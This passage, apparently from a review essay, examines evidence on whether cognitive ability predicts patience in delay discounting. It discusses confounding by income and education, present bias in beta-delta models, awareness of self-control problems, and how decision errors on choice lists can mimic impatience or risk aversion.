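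The strength of the link did not depend on how researchers measured discounting, how they presented the choices or which type of intelligence they tested. The link was as strong for verbal tests as for combinations of verbal and non-verbal tests. It was weaker where chance decided whether participants would be paid or for which choice, as in Germany, which may partly explain why the German figure is only about half the pooled one.

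Another reason is that the German tests were so short. The two scores correlated at 0.41, and a standard formula, 2 × 0.41 / (1 + 0.41), estimates the reliability of their average at about 0.58. Discounting tasks are imprecise as well. According to Keidel and colleagues, when people repeat one up to a year later, their old and new scores correlate at 0.5 to 0.8. Dividing 0.124 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives a corrected correlation between 0.18 and 0.23. The same correction would raise the figures from other studies, but by less where the ability tests were longer, so the gap between Germany and the pooled estimate is smaller than it looks.

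Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020) raise a more serious objection in *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality*. More than half of the pooled studies tested children. Only three of the rest avoided special groups such as psychiatric patients or people who abused drugs, and only one of those three found a significant correlation. The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary adults.

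Counting significant results is a poor way to judge three studies, because a small study will often miss a real but weak link. A researcher needs nearly 150 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23. Keidel and colleagues report that Shamosh and Gray also found a stronger link in samples that were older, better educated, more intelligent or wealthier. If children had inflated the average, the older samples should have shown a weaker link. But this comparison was exploratory, and age and education overlapped so much among the few studies that nobody can tell which of them mattered. Yeh and colleagues are right that there was little evidence on healthy adults in 2008, but they have not shown that the estimate was wrong. Their own data provide a test of it.

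When Keidel and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, they still relied on the 2008 average and called for larger studies or a new meta-analysis.

### One set of choices scored four ways

The finding that the discounting measure made no difference comes from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways. Basile and Toplak compared measures within one group by scoring the same answers from 99 students in four ways. The first two scores were k from the hyperbolic formula and the average sum now that a student valued as much as the later reward. The third was the area under the student's discounting curve, which is close to 1 for someone who hardly discounts and close to 0 for someone who discounts almost everything. The fourth was the number of high-return offers the student accepted.

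Intelligence, estimated from a vocabulary test and a pattern-reasoning test, correlated with patience at between 0.27 and 0.30 on all four patience scores. All four scores come from the same answers, so they amount to one finding, but their agreement means the choice of formula is unlikely to create or hide the link. The size of the link is much less certain, because with 99 students a measured correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.08 and 0.44.

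The students also took tests of executive function, meaning the control of attention and behaviour, and filled in a questionnaire about how much they consider distant consequences when they act. When Basile and Toplak controlled for both, only the questionnaire predicted patience to a statistically significant degree, and intelligence no longer did. This is weak evidence that intelligence contributes nothing, because there were so few students and their intelligence and questionnaire scores were correlated at 0.42. Intelligence may also make people patient by leading them to think about distant consequences, in which case controlling for the questionnaire would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. The same ambiguity affects adjustments for income and education.

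### Eleven tests in 1,206 young adults

Yeh and colleagues used data from the Human Connectome Project, an American study that maps the brains of healthy adults. Its 1,206 participants were aged 22 to 37, and it excluded people with a significant history of psychiatric disorder or substance abuse. The participants took 11 cognitive tests over two days, a far more thorough assessment than the two 90-second tasks used in Germany.

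Yeh and colleagues asked participants to choose between a hypothetical sum today and either $200 or $40,000 after a delay of one month to ten years. The first question might offer $100 today or $200 in a month. If the participant chose to wait, today's offer rose to $150, and if not, it fell to $50. Each further adjustment was half the size of the one before, so five questions gave an estimate of what the delayed sum was worth to the participant today. The researchers repeated this for six delays and computed the area under the curve of estimated value against delay.

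They also extracted g, the factor common to the 11 test scores. It correlated with patience at 0.21 for the $200 amount and 0.25 for the $40,000 amount. These correlations, from healthy adults, are close to the pooled figure, so the size of the pooled estimate is better supported than Yeh and colleagues' criticism might suggest.

The individual tests gave more varied results. The table shows each test's loading on the common factor and its correlation with patience over the $40,000, before and after Yeh and colleagues controlled for income and education.

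| Test | Weight on common factor | Correlation with patience | With income and education held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Reading words aloud | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Judging the angle of lines | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Completing patterns | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Sustained attention | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Working memory | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Memory for words | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
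| Switching between rules | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Memory for picture sequences | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Ignoring distractions | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Processing speed | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

After the adjustment, only the top four tests still correlated significantly with patience, for both the $200 and the $40,000. Across both amounts, the correlations that had been significant fell from an average of 0.18 to 0.12. Yeh and colleagues conclude that patience is related to particular abilities, mainly language and spatial perception, and is not simply a sign of general cognitive ability.

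The table also supports a different conclusion. The four surviving tests are the ones with the greatest weight on the common factor, as Yeh and colleagues note. Across all 11 tests, those with more weight on the common factor also correlate more strongly with patience (r ≈ 0.8), as we would expect if general ability explained the link and each test correlated with patience to the extent that it measures general ability. *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting*, a brain-imaging study by Shamosh and others, is consistent with this, since it found that working memory explained nothing beyond what g did. Language tests might also stand out because they reflect schooling, which has its own link with patience. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

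Some of the results conflict with other studies. Shenhav, Rand and Greene found a correlation of only 0.07 between vocabulary and patience in their online sample of 321, and chance alone does not easily explain the difference from 0.27. In Germany, symbol matching, which is mostly a test of speed, predicted patience slightly better than animal naming did, while the American speed test barely predicted it. The German sample included old people, whose mental speed has declined, but age cannot fully explain the difference, because holding age, sex and height constant weakened the German link between patience and the combined score by only an eighth.

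### Confound or consequence: income and education

Dohmen and colleagues repeated their analysis several times, holding more characteristics constant each time. To measure access to cash, they asked participants whether they could pay an unexpected bill of €1,000 within two weeks.

| Characteristics held constant | Rows earlier per standard deviation of ability | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 415 |
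| Sex, age and height | 1.35 | 413 |
| Also education and number of children | 1.26 | 413 |
| Also household income and access to cash | 1.13 | 391 |
| Also personality | 0.97 | 384 |

Adjusting for education, children, income and access to cash, in addition to sex, age and height, reduced the link between ability and patience by about a further sixth. The remaining link is statistically significant only by a loose standard, partly because the sample had shrunk. Income also predicted patience in its own right. In the analysis that included income and access to cash, households with twice the income switched about 1.7 rows earlier, a larger difference than the one associated with a standard deviation of ability.

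The case for adjusting is that money might produce both high scores and patient choices. A child from a wealthy home may get better schooling and do better on tests, and as an adult she can afford to wait for a payment. Someone who is behind on the rent may take €100 today even if his discount rate is low. Yeh and colleagues cite experiments in which changing how much people have to live on changed how steeply they discounted. On this view, the adjusted correlation is more accurate. The German adjustment may be too weak, because one yes-or-no question about a €1,000 bill is a crude measure of hardship.

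The opposing case is that income and education are partly results of ability. Suppose abler people stay in school longer, and schooling teaches them to plan ahead. Their patience is then an effect of their ability by way of school, and holding education constant removes part of the effect. The arithmetic is identical in both cases. The formula for the correlation between ability (A) and patience (P) with income (M) held constant is

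(r_AP − r_AM × r_PM) / √((1 − r_AM²) × (1 − r_PM²))

where r_AP is the ordinary correlation between ability and patience, and so on. If r_AP is 0.25, r_AM is 0.4 and r_PM is 0.25, the result is 0.17, a reduction of a third. Nothing in the formula depends on whether income causes ability or ability causes income, so the size of the drop cannot settle the argument.

Adjusting for income can bring the estimate closer to the true value, but it can also push the estimate below that value if patience itself raises income. Yeh and colleagues think causation probably runs in both directions, since steep discounting goes with problems such as substance use that can damage a person's education and work. Suppose that ability and patience are unrelated and that each correlates with income at 0.4. Among people who earn the same, those with less ability must on average have more of something else that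 raises income, such as patience. With income held constant, the correlation between ability and patience is therefore −0.19, even though the two are unrelated.

Genetic data suggest that education is more than a marker of a wealthy childhood. Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, analysed 134,935 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe who had answered 27 questions about sooner and later rewards. They estimated genetic correlations, which show how far two traits are associated with the same genetic variants. Steep discounting had a genetic correlation of −0.39 with intelligence, −0.43 with household income and −0.57 with educational attainment. Patience therefore overlaps genetically more with education than with intelligence, so adjusting for education removes more than differences in intelligence or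 family wealth. However, parents pass on their circumstances along with their genes, so a genetic correlation can partly reflect the home environment.

These figures describe only the part of each trait that common genetic variants explain, so they can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.23. For discounting, that part is about 10% of the variation. Even if these variants explained all the variation in intelligence, a genetic correlation of 0.39 would contribute at most 0.39 × √0.10, or about 0.12, to the ordinary correlation between the two traits.

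Childhood circumstances are a cleaner test of confounding, because an adult's ability and patience cannot have caused them. *Childhood socioeconomic position relates to adult decision-making*, a study across many countries, found that adults from poorer childhood homes discounted more steeply, but the effect was tiny (d = −0.05, or a correlation of about 0.03). Even if childhood position correlated with adult ability at 0.4, it could account for only about 0.01 of the correlation between ability and patience. The comparison held current employment constant, which may have hidden part of the effect of childhood position.

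Evidence linking children's patience to their parents' education is mixed. *Parents, but not their children, demonstrate greater delay discounting with resource scarcity* compared 411 parents with their children. The parents' patience correlated at 0.24 with their education and 0.28 with their income. The children's patience correlated at only 0.03 and 0.08 with the same measures, which could be due to chance. *Delay discounting and family history of psychopathology in children ages 9–11* did find a link with education. Children whose parents had a bachelor's degree discounted less steeply than children whose parents had not finished high school, and the gap was about twice as large as the one between girls and boys.

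Upbringing therefore seems too weakly linked to adult discounting to explain most of the correlation with ability, though it may explain some. Shortage of money in adulthood remains a plausible explanation for part of the correlation, because parents' choices did vary with their own income. Adjusting for adult income cannot isolate the effect of this shortage, because ability and patience may themselves raise income.

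## Present bias and time-consistent choice

Most of the evidence that people with higher cognitive ability are more patient comes from choices in which the earlier payment was immediate. That leaves open whether they have a higher δ or a β closer to 1, and only the second would make them better at keeping to their plans.

"Two-systems" theories of choice gave economists a reason to expect cognitive ability to be linked to patience through present bias (β). In these theories, a patient, deliberative system competes with an impulsive one, and deliberation draws on a limited supply of mental resources such as working memory. If people with high test scores have more of these resources, they should be better at resisting an immediate reward. They should have no such advantage when both rewards are weeks away, because neither is an immediate temptation.

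Testing for present bias requires two choice lists, one starting today and one starting later. Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is "Behavioral"?*, gave such lists to Chilean school-leavers, and Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, gave them to American truck drivers. The two teams reached different conclusions.

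### Students in Santiago

Benjamin and colleagues recruited final-year students at a semi-private school in Santiago. More than 80% of them had spent their whole schooling there, so differences between schools can explain little of any link between ability and patience. The researchers measured ability by averaging each student's marks on practice papers for the maths section of the national university entrance exam. The marks ranged from the 32nd to the 99th percentile of all test-takers.

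In 2004, 92 students chose between 500 pesos (about $0.79) "right now" and another sum a week later. The later sum rose from 450 to 950 pesos in steps of 100. Benjamin and colleagues counted how often each student picked the larger sum, because they saw no good reason to turn down even 550 pesos, a 10% return for a week's wait. In 2005, another 81 students did the same task and made a second set of choices, between 500 pesos in four weeks and another sum in five.

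| Choice | Students who always took the larger sum | Change in that share per standard deviation of maths score | Estimated effect of maths score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004: now or in one week | 28% | +7 points | 0.21 (0.11) |
| 2005: now or in one week | 22% | +11 points | 0.39 (0.13) |
| 2005: in four weeks or in five | 30% | +6 points | 0.17 (0.12) |

The last column comes from an ordered probit, a statistical model for ordered outcomes, such as the number of times, from 0 to 6, that a student picks the larger sum. It shows how far a student's underlying tendency to wait shifts when her maths score is one standard deviation higher. The 2005 estimates barely changed when the researchers held constant the parents' schooling, the household's income and the value of the family's cars.

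Maths scores predicted patience when a payment was close, with an estimate of 0.39. Among the same students, the link was weaker and not statistically significant when both payments were distant, which appears to fit the two-systems theories. But the 95% confidence interval for the distant payments runs from −0.07 to 0.41, which includes 0.39, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the two effects apart.

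They also counted present-biased choices, in which a student waited for the larger sum when both payments were weeks away but took the smaller one when it was due immediately. Students with higher maths scores made slightly fewer such choices, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This count is the closest the study comes to measuring present bias, so the evidence from Santiago that ability reduces present bias is weak.

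The link between ability and patience for near payments has another possible explanation. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that abler students may see a few hundred pesos as a tiny part of their lifetime finances, and so find the larger sum obviously better. Students who think this way should be more patient on both lists, not just the one that starts now. A clear gap between the lists would have been evidence against this explanation, but the study did not find a clear one. High ability did not guarantee patience. In a pilot study at Harvard, a third of the undergraduates with a perfect score on the maths SAT made at least one impatient choice.

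### Trainee truck drivers

Burks and colleagues ran their experiment at a trucking company's training school in the American Midwest, on 23 Saturdays in 2005 and 2006. Of the trainees they invited, 91% took part, and the final sample was 1,066 people. The main ability test was Raven's matrices, in which people complete abstract patterns without using words or numbers.

The later payment was always $80, and the earlier one fell from $75 to $45 in steps of $5. Each driver completed this list for four pairs of dates: today or tomorrow, today or Thursday, Monday or the Monday after, and Monday or four weeks later. Two people in each group of up to 30 received the payment they had chosen in one randomly selected row.

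The supporting material to an earlier version, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2008), *Cognitive Skills Explain Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment among Truckers*, sets out how they separated β from δ. They first estimated x, the earlier sum that a driver valued as much as the $80. In the beta-delta model,

x = β × δᵗ × 80 if the earlier payment is today
x = δᵗ × 80 if the earlier payment is on Monday

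where t is the number of days between the two payments. Take a driver with a β of 0.9 and a daily δ of 0.99. She would accept about $71 today instead of $80 tomorrow, and about $68 today instead of $80 on Thursday. On Monday she would accept about $75 instead of $80 a week later, or $60 instead of $80 four weeks later. Working backwards, the choices that start on Monday reveal δ, and the extra discount in the choices that start today reveals β.

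Both β and δ rose with IQ, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.13 respectively. Both correlations were about 0.20 with a broader measure of ability that added a numeracy test and a planning game. The bottom quarter on the IQ test required about 6% more interest per day in the short run, and about 6% more per month in the long run, than the top quarter. Drivers with higher scores were still more patient on both measures after Burks and colleagues adjusted for schooling, age, race, sex, household income and personality.

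Burks and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that ability works mainly through impulse control, because impulses should affect β much more than δ. Their working paper makes a more direct comparison by estimating the link between IQ and the logarithm of x/80, a measure of patience, separately for choices with and without an immediate payment. The estimates were 0.176 with an immediate payment and 0.184 without, each with a standard error of about 0.04, so drivers with higher IQs were more patient even when no immediate payment was available.

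### Ability and the length of the wait

Among the drivers, β rises with IQ, which means, if the model is right, that abler drivers were less present-biased as well as more patient. The table helps show why the model assigns them both advantages. For each of the four pairs of dates, it gives the number of extra rows, out of seven, in which a driver who solved every IQ problem would wait, compared with one who solved half of them.

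| Choice | Days of waiting | Extra rows | With schooling, income, work history and credit score held constant | With numeracy and planning also held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Today or Thursday | 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Monday or a week later | 7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Monday or four weeks later | 28 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Abler drivers had an advantage of about one row for every pair of dates. If they differed only in δ, their advantage should grow with the length of the wait, from tiny for one day to large for 28, because δ applies again for every extra day. If they differed only in β, it should disappear when the earlier payment is on Monday. The beta-delta model can fit the observed pattern only by giving abler drivers both a higher β, to explain the advantage over one day, and a higher δ, to explain the advantage over four weeks.

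An advantage that is the same for one day as for 28 may have little to do with time. More able drivers might, for example, have made fewer careless choices, which would look like patience on a list where waiting usually pays well.

The last column suggests numeracy as another explanation. When Burks and colleagues held numeracy and the planning game constant, the link with IQ shrank by more than half for all four pairs of dates and was no longer statistically significant, while numeracy predicted waiting for every pair. This fits the evidence that people who are good with numbers see more easily how much an offer pays. But numeracy and IQ scores overlap, and both contain measurement error, so a regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

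Skill at Hit 15, a planning game, was not significantly related to patience once the analysis included IQ and numeracy. In the game, a person and a computer take turns adding one, two or three points to a total, and whoever reaches 15 wins. A good player reasons backwards from 15 to the current move. If patience came from thinking several steps ahead, skill at this game should have predicted it.

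### Which result deserves more weight

In both studies, abler people were more patient when one payment was immediate. The results differ for choices between two future payments, and sample size may explain much of the difference. The pooled estimate for immediate payments across both Chilean studies was 0.28. If the true effect for distant payments were also 0.28, a study as precise as the 2005 one would fail to detect it nearly four times in ten. The drivers' estimate for future payments was more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

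The drivers' study gives weaker evidence on whether the link is *stronger* for immediate payments. The two estimates, 0.176 and 0.184, are almost equal, but if their errors were independent, the true difference could be up to about 0.12 in either direction. So impulse control could still explain part of the link.

The dates also differed. The drivers' "future" choices began on Monday, only two days after the session, while the distant list in Santiago began four weeks ahead. If money on Monday feels almost like money now, β would affect the drivers' future choices too, and the comparison would understate the role of impulse control. The longer delay in Santiago gives a cleaner contrast.

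But the Chilean students who chose money "right now" received it at lunchtime the next day, which probably weakened any present bias. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) found that, across experiments, estimates of present bias for money depend on how long people wait for the payment that counts as "now". It also cites an experiment by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours was enough to reduce present bias substantially. If the delay had a similar effect in Chile, the students' choices involved little temptation, and impulse control is a less natural explanation for the link with maths scores.

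Differences between the ability tests are unlikely to explain the disagreement. A maths exam is closer to a numeracy test than to Raven's matrices, and among the drivers, numeracy predicted patience whether or not a payment was immediate.

### How much present bias there is to predict

Both experiments paid people in money, and people show little present bias about money. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, pooled 86 studies that estimated β and δ. The average β was 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). So a reward worth 100 loses about 6 if it is money, and about 25 if it is not, merely because it is not immediate. Present bias was weakest for money, stronger for real effort, and strongest for rewards such as food and drink.

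The figure for money includes a correction for selective reporting, the tendency of researchers to publish the estimates that show an effect. Cheung and colleagues found no sign of it for other rewards. Imai and colleagues had earlier examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used a different method, in which participants divide a budget between two dates instead of choosing one. They too found that the type of reward was the main reason why estimates differed. The difference between reward types shrank when they corrected for selective reporting, so the gap between 0.938 and 0.750 is probably less certain than the two confidence intervals suggest.

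A gap in this direction makes sense because people can receive money and spend it later, but they experience tedious work as they do it and food as they eat it.

A β of 0.938 is hard to detect with an ordinary choice list. A Chilean student with this β and a weekly δ of 1 would value 550 pesos in a week at 516, which is more than 500, so she would wait. She would also wait in the other rows, which offer even more for waiting, and she would make the same choices on the distant list. The lists would reveal her present bias only if her β were below 0.91. Anyone with a β of 0.938 and a weekly δ above about 0.97 would also make the same choices on both lists. Someone with a weekly δ of 0.97 is already very impatient, since she would value money a year away at only a fifth of its amount.

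The average does not show how much people differ, and ability could still predict which people have a β far below 1. The bottom and top quarters of the drivers differed by about 6% in the short-run measure, which is as large as the average penalty for money in the pooled studies. But much of the variation in measured present bias may be error. Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, measured present bias in 87 people at an Australian university. For sums of $100 and $130, they classified 37% as present-biased and 33% as *future-biased*, or more patient about near payments than about distant ones. Few theories predict so much future bias, but careless or uncertain answers would produce both biases about equally often. Tests of ability cannot predict measured differences in β to the extent that those differences are random.

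Choices about food and effort are therefore better than choices about money for testing whether ability is linked to present bias, but almost all the evidence on ability comes from choices about money. The closest evidence on food and exercise is a German survey about body weight, which bears more on whether people know their own weaknesses than on how strong those weaknesses are.

### Choosing again when the date arrives

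In both Santiago and the Midwest, people answered every question in one sitting and never faced the same choice again when the payment was due. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards*, argue that such designs do not truly test time inconsistency, and that only following people over time can show whether they carry out their plans.

Three questions show the difference. On 1 March, an experimenter asks Ruth to choose between 100 on 1 March and 110 on 8 March (question A), and between 100 on 29 March and 110 on 5 April (question B). On 29 March, he asks her question B again (question C). A and B differ in how far away the payments are. B and C concern the same payments, but she answers them four weeks apart, so only comparing B with C tests time consistency.

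| A: asked on 1 March, near payments | B: asked on 1 March, distant payments | C: asked on 29 March, same payments as B | Reversal in one sitting (A against B)? | Keeps to her plan (B against C)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 100 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 110 | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 110 | 110 | 100 | No | No |
| 110 | 110 | 110 | No | Yes |

A reversal in one sitting predicts a broken plan only if Ruth's attitude to waiting stays the same during the month. She can show a reversal on 1 March and still keep to her plan if she becomes more patient, as in the second row, or break a plan without having shown a reversal if she becomes less patient, as in the third.

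Halevy's results suggest that such changes of attitude are common. Even if Benjamin and colleagues had found a strong link between maths scores and reversals, the link would not have shown that abler students keep to their plans.

The opposite mistake is possible too, because people can give extra weight to present enjoyment without being inconsistent, as Ericson and Laibson point out. Researchers who asked people twice would also need to know what had happened in between, because Ruth's choices alone cannot show whether she took the 100 out of temptation or to pay for a car repair. Abler people tend to earn more and may be less likely to face a sudden shortage of cash, so they could keep to their plans more often without having more self-control.

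Cheung, Tymula and Wang's 2022 experiment followed people over time and found that present bias differed between money, healthy food and unhealthy food. Few studies test the same people repeatedly, and even fewer link ability to actual changes of mind. It is therefore still largely unknown whether abler people are more time-consistent, although they are clearly somewhat more patient.

### Knowing one's own bias

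Ability could also help people indirectly, by making them aware of their own present bias. Economists call people *sophisticated* if they foresee their bias and *naive* if they do not. In the model that Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin published in 1999, a person has a true β and a belief about her future β, written β̂ ("beta-hat"). A fully sophisticated person has β̂ = β. A fully naive person has β̂ = 1, so she expects to behave without bias. In later work they allowed for people in between, who know they are biased but underestimate how much.

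Ana, the present-biased exerciser, shows why partial awareness may not help. Her β is 0.7, and exercise costs her 8 in effort on the day and brings benefits worth 10 later. If β̂ is what she believes her β will be, she expects to exercise tomorrow when −8 + β̂ × 10 is positive, that is, when β̂ is above 0.8. With a β̂ of 0.9, she knows she has a weakness but still expects to go to the gym, so she sees no need to arrange to meet a friend there. Tomorrow she stays at home, because 0.7 × 10 is less than 8. She foresees the problem, and has a reason to commit herself, only if her β̂ is below 0.8.

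According to Zhang and Greiner's review of studies on work and gym attendance, people on average foresee a third or less of their present bias. People with higher cognitive ability could therefore foresee much more of theirs than the average person does.

*Sophistication about Self-Control* (Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues, 2021) found some evidence that they do. For the study, interviewers on a representative German survey asked people in 2017 what they weighed, what they would ideally weigh in a year, and what they expected to weigh by then. A year later, interviewers asked for their weight again. The analysis covered 1,514 people who wanted to lose weight or stay the same. Those who did not expect to reach their ideal weight counted as aware of a self-control problem (37%). Those who expected to reach it but failed counted as naive (29%). Those who expected to reach it and did counted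 as time-consistent (34%).

The aware group scored higher than the naive group on intelligence tests of both reasoning with unfamiliar material and acquired knowledge. Members of the aware group also had better-educated parents. Cobb-Clark and colleagues had expected the link with intelligence, because noticing one's own weaknesses takes some capacity for reflection.

The result is plausible, but the classification is rough. Someone who does not expect to reach her ideal weight may not care enough to try, which is different from knowing that she will give in to temptation. The naive people are, by definition, those who made a wrong forecast, and abler people may be better at forecasting in general, including things unrelated to self-control. The aware group was also over 4 kilograms heavier on average than the naive group, though no taller, and a larger problem may be easier to notice. More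 than 80% of the people classified as time-consistent were already at their ideal weight when the study began, so many of them may never have had a difficult plan to keep.

Zhang and Greiner gave their 87 participants a demanding test of working memory and treated a high score as a sign that a person could foresee her own present bias. They then offered participants the chance to restrict their own later choices.

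The experimenters first found out how long each person would wait. Suppose Tom would wait up to 6 weeks to receive $130 instead of $100 when the $100 is due next week, but up to 10 weeks when the $100 is due further in the future. The experimenters would then offer him a choice between $100 at a later date and $130 about 8 weeks after that. Today he would prefer to wait for the $130, but when the time comes, he will be willing to wait only 6 weeks and will take the $100. If he foresees this, he should accept a free offer to commit to the $130 in advance.

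Most people turned down offers to commit themselves in advance. Among the present-biased participants, only about 30% accepted a free commitment, and no more than 6% accepted one that cost $2. Present-biased people with higher scores on the memory test were no more likely to commit themselves. But when asked about a hypothetical savings product that restricted withdrawals, people who were both present-biased and high-scoring were more likely to say they would sign up.

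This is weak evidence against a link between ability and awareness. Only about 30 people in the experiment were present-biased, and a memory test measures awareness indirectly at best. People who turn down a commitment are not necessarily naive, since they may be unsure about the future and want to keep their options open. Zhang and Greiner cite an experiment on gym attendance in which making people more aware of their bias reduced take-up of commitment contracts. The earliest payment in Zhang and Greiner's own experiment was also a week away, so they measured whether people's discount rates fall with delay, not whether people give in to immediate rewards.

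Awareness of present bias would not always make people choose better. Suppose Ana has a bottle of wine that would be worth 8 to her if she drank it this year, 11 next year, 15 the year after and 20 in the final year. Someone with no present bias and a δ of 1 would wait for the 20. If Ana is naive, she expects to wait too. She keeps the bottle for two years, because a future 20 is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14 to her, more than 8 or 11. In the third year she drinks it, because 15 now is worth more to her than 14.

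If Ana is fully aware of her present bias, she knows she will drink the wine in the third year at the latest. In the second year she would compare 11 now with 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, and drink it then. Knowing this, in the first year she compares 8 now with 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, and opens the bottle. She gets 8, while a naive Ana would have waited until the second year and got 11. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that awareness can leave people worse off in this way when the reward comes at once and the cost comes later. When the cost comes first, as with exercise or study, awareness makes people less likely to put off a one-time task.

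## Errors that look like impatience

Truck drivers who did well on the IQ test appeared more patient than the others by about the same amount whether the wait was one day or four weeks, which would make sense if they made fewer careless choices. If less able people make more mistakes on choice lists and researchers read those mistakes as preferences, a study could link ability to patience even if abler people mind waiting as much as others do.

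Economists call random or careless errors in choices *decision noise*. On a choice list, these errors usually don't cancel out, because random answers land in the middle of the list on average, and most people's true preferences lie elsewhere.

### A list with 20 rows

Suppose the later payment on a list rises over 20 rows, so that the sooner someone switches to it, the more patient she looks. Nina and Omar are equally patient. If they answer carefully, both switch at row 4. Nina makes an error 10% of the time and Omar 40% of the time, and anyone who makes an error switches at a random row. The average of the rows from 1 to 20 is 10.5, so the average switching row is

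(1 − e) × s + e × 10.5

where s is the true switching row and e is the error rate. Nina's average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 4.65. Omar's is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 6.6, so he looks less patient than she does. If their true row is 16, the same error rates make Omar look more patient.

| True switching row | Nina's average (10% errors) | Omar's average (40% errors) | Who looks more patient |
|---|---|---|---|
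| 4 | 4.65 | 6.6 | Nina |
| 12 | 11.85 | 11.4 | Omar, slightly |
| 16 | 15.45 | 13.8 | Omar |

Suppose half of a population is like Nina, half is like Omar, and everyone's true row is 4. The correlation between being careful and looking patient is then about 0.24, almost exactly what Shamosh and Gray found for intelligence, even though everyone is equally patient. If everyone's true row is 16, the correlation is about −0.22. Real people also differ in patience, which would shrink both correlations, and a gap of 30 percentage points in error rates is large. But the example shows that errors alone can produce a correlation of a realistic size, and that its sign depends on which rows the experimenter chose to print.

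The result does not depend on this kind of mistake. If Omar instead ticked the wrong box in a few separate rows, his choices would still move towards an even split between the two options.

### The same problem in studies of risk

Researchers first tested this argument on attitudes to risk. Dohmen et al., Benjamin et al. and Burks et al. had all found that people with higher cognitive ability were more willing to take risks. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Tyran et al. (2013) suspected that the lists produced this result, so they gave Danish adults two lists that differed in where a careful person should switch.

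Each row offered two lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes. In the first list, the safer lottery always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns, while the riskier one paid either 5 crowns or a prize that rose from 60 to 220 down the list. A careful person who is indifferent to risk picks the safer lottery twice in the first list and five times in the second before switching. Random answers produce, on average, five safe choices out of ten on either list, so a careless person who is indifferent to risk looks cautious on the first. Most people are somewhat cautious and should make more than five safe choices on the second list if they answer carefully, so carelessness makes them look bolder than they are.

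Participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 abstract pattern problems. Those with higher scores looked less averse to risk on the first list (a correlation of −0.085 among 1,611 people) but more averse on the second (0.129 among 1,040). The same reversal appeared among the 793 people who completed both lists, so differences between the two samples cannot explain it.

Andersson and colleagues then estimated risk aversion and noise together. When they let ability affect only risk aversion, people with higher ability appeared less risk-averse. When they let it affect noise as well, the link with risk aversion fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, while the link between ability and noise was strong. Dohmen and colleagues had supported their finding with a hypothetical question about risk, but people answered it only once, so it can't be used to measure how noisy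 their answers are.

The correlations in Denmark were small, and only about 11% of the people invited took part in the first round. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis that covers a wider range of people and lists, with 62 correlations from 30 studies and 18,422 participants. The average correlation between ability and risk aversion was −0.03, with a 95% credible interval from −0.08 to 0.02. The average was −0.10 for the 36 correlations from tasks on which random answers look risk-averse, and 0.02 for the ten from balanced tasks.

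This supports the error argument, but only in one direction. Tasks on which random answers look bold should have given positive correlations, but the 14 correlations from those tasks averaged 0.01. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues put the German list in this group, although their own worked example shows that random answers on it look cautious. This apparent coding error may have blurred the comparison a little, but one misplaced correlation out of 14 is unlikely to hide a large effect.

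### Discounting without any delay

Errors matter for patience too, and the clearest evidence comes from tasks that involve no waiting. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether discount rates fall with delay because of how people feel about time or because the problem is hard. They gave 500 online participants 18 ordinary choice lists about hypothetical delayed payments and 18 "mirrors" of those lists. Instead of $50 in 12 months, a mirror offered $50 reduced by 4% twelve times and paid immediately. The correct value is $50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. Participants had a one-in-five chance of a bonus based on their choices in the mirrors or in a separate task about risk, so a wrong value could cost them money.

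People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. The annual discount rates implied by their answers fell 86% as steeply with the number of steps as they did with real delay. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta formula to the valuations of shrinking payments, they recovered the true δ of 0.96, along with a β of 0.85. Economists would normally read a β of 0.85 as clear evidence of present bias, but present bias can't explain it here because every payment was immediate.

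People who undervalued a payment that shrank six times also tended to undervalue a payment six months away. The correlation was 0.34 after the researchers removed differences between the problems. Impatience cannot affect how people value the shrinking payment, so the two tasks must share something else, most plausibly a rough way of handling the calculation. Since everyone did both tasks, some people may also have carried a rule of thumb from one to the other, which would inflate the correlation.

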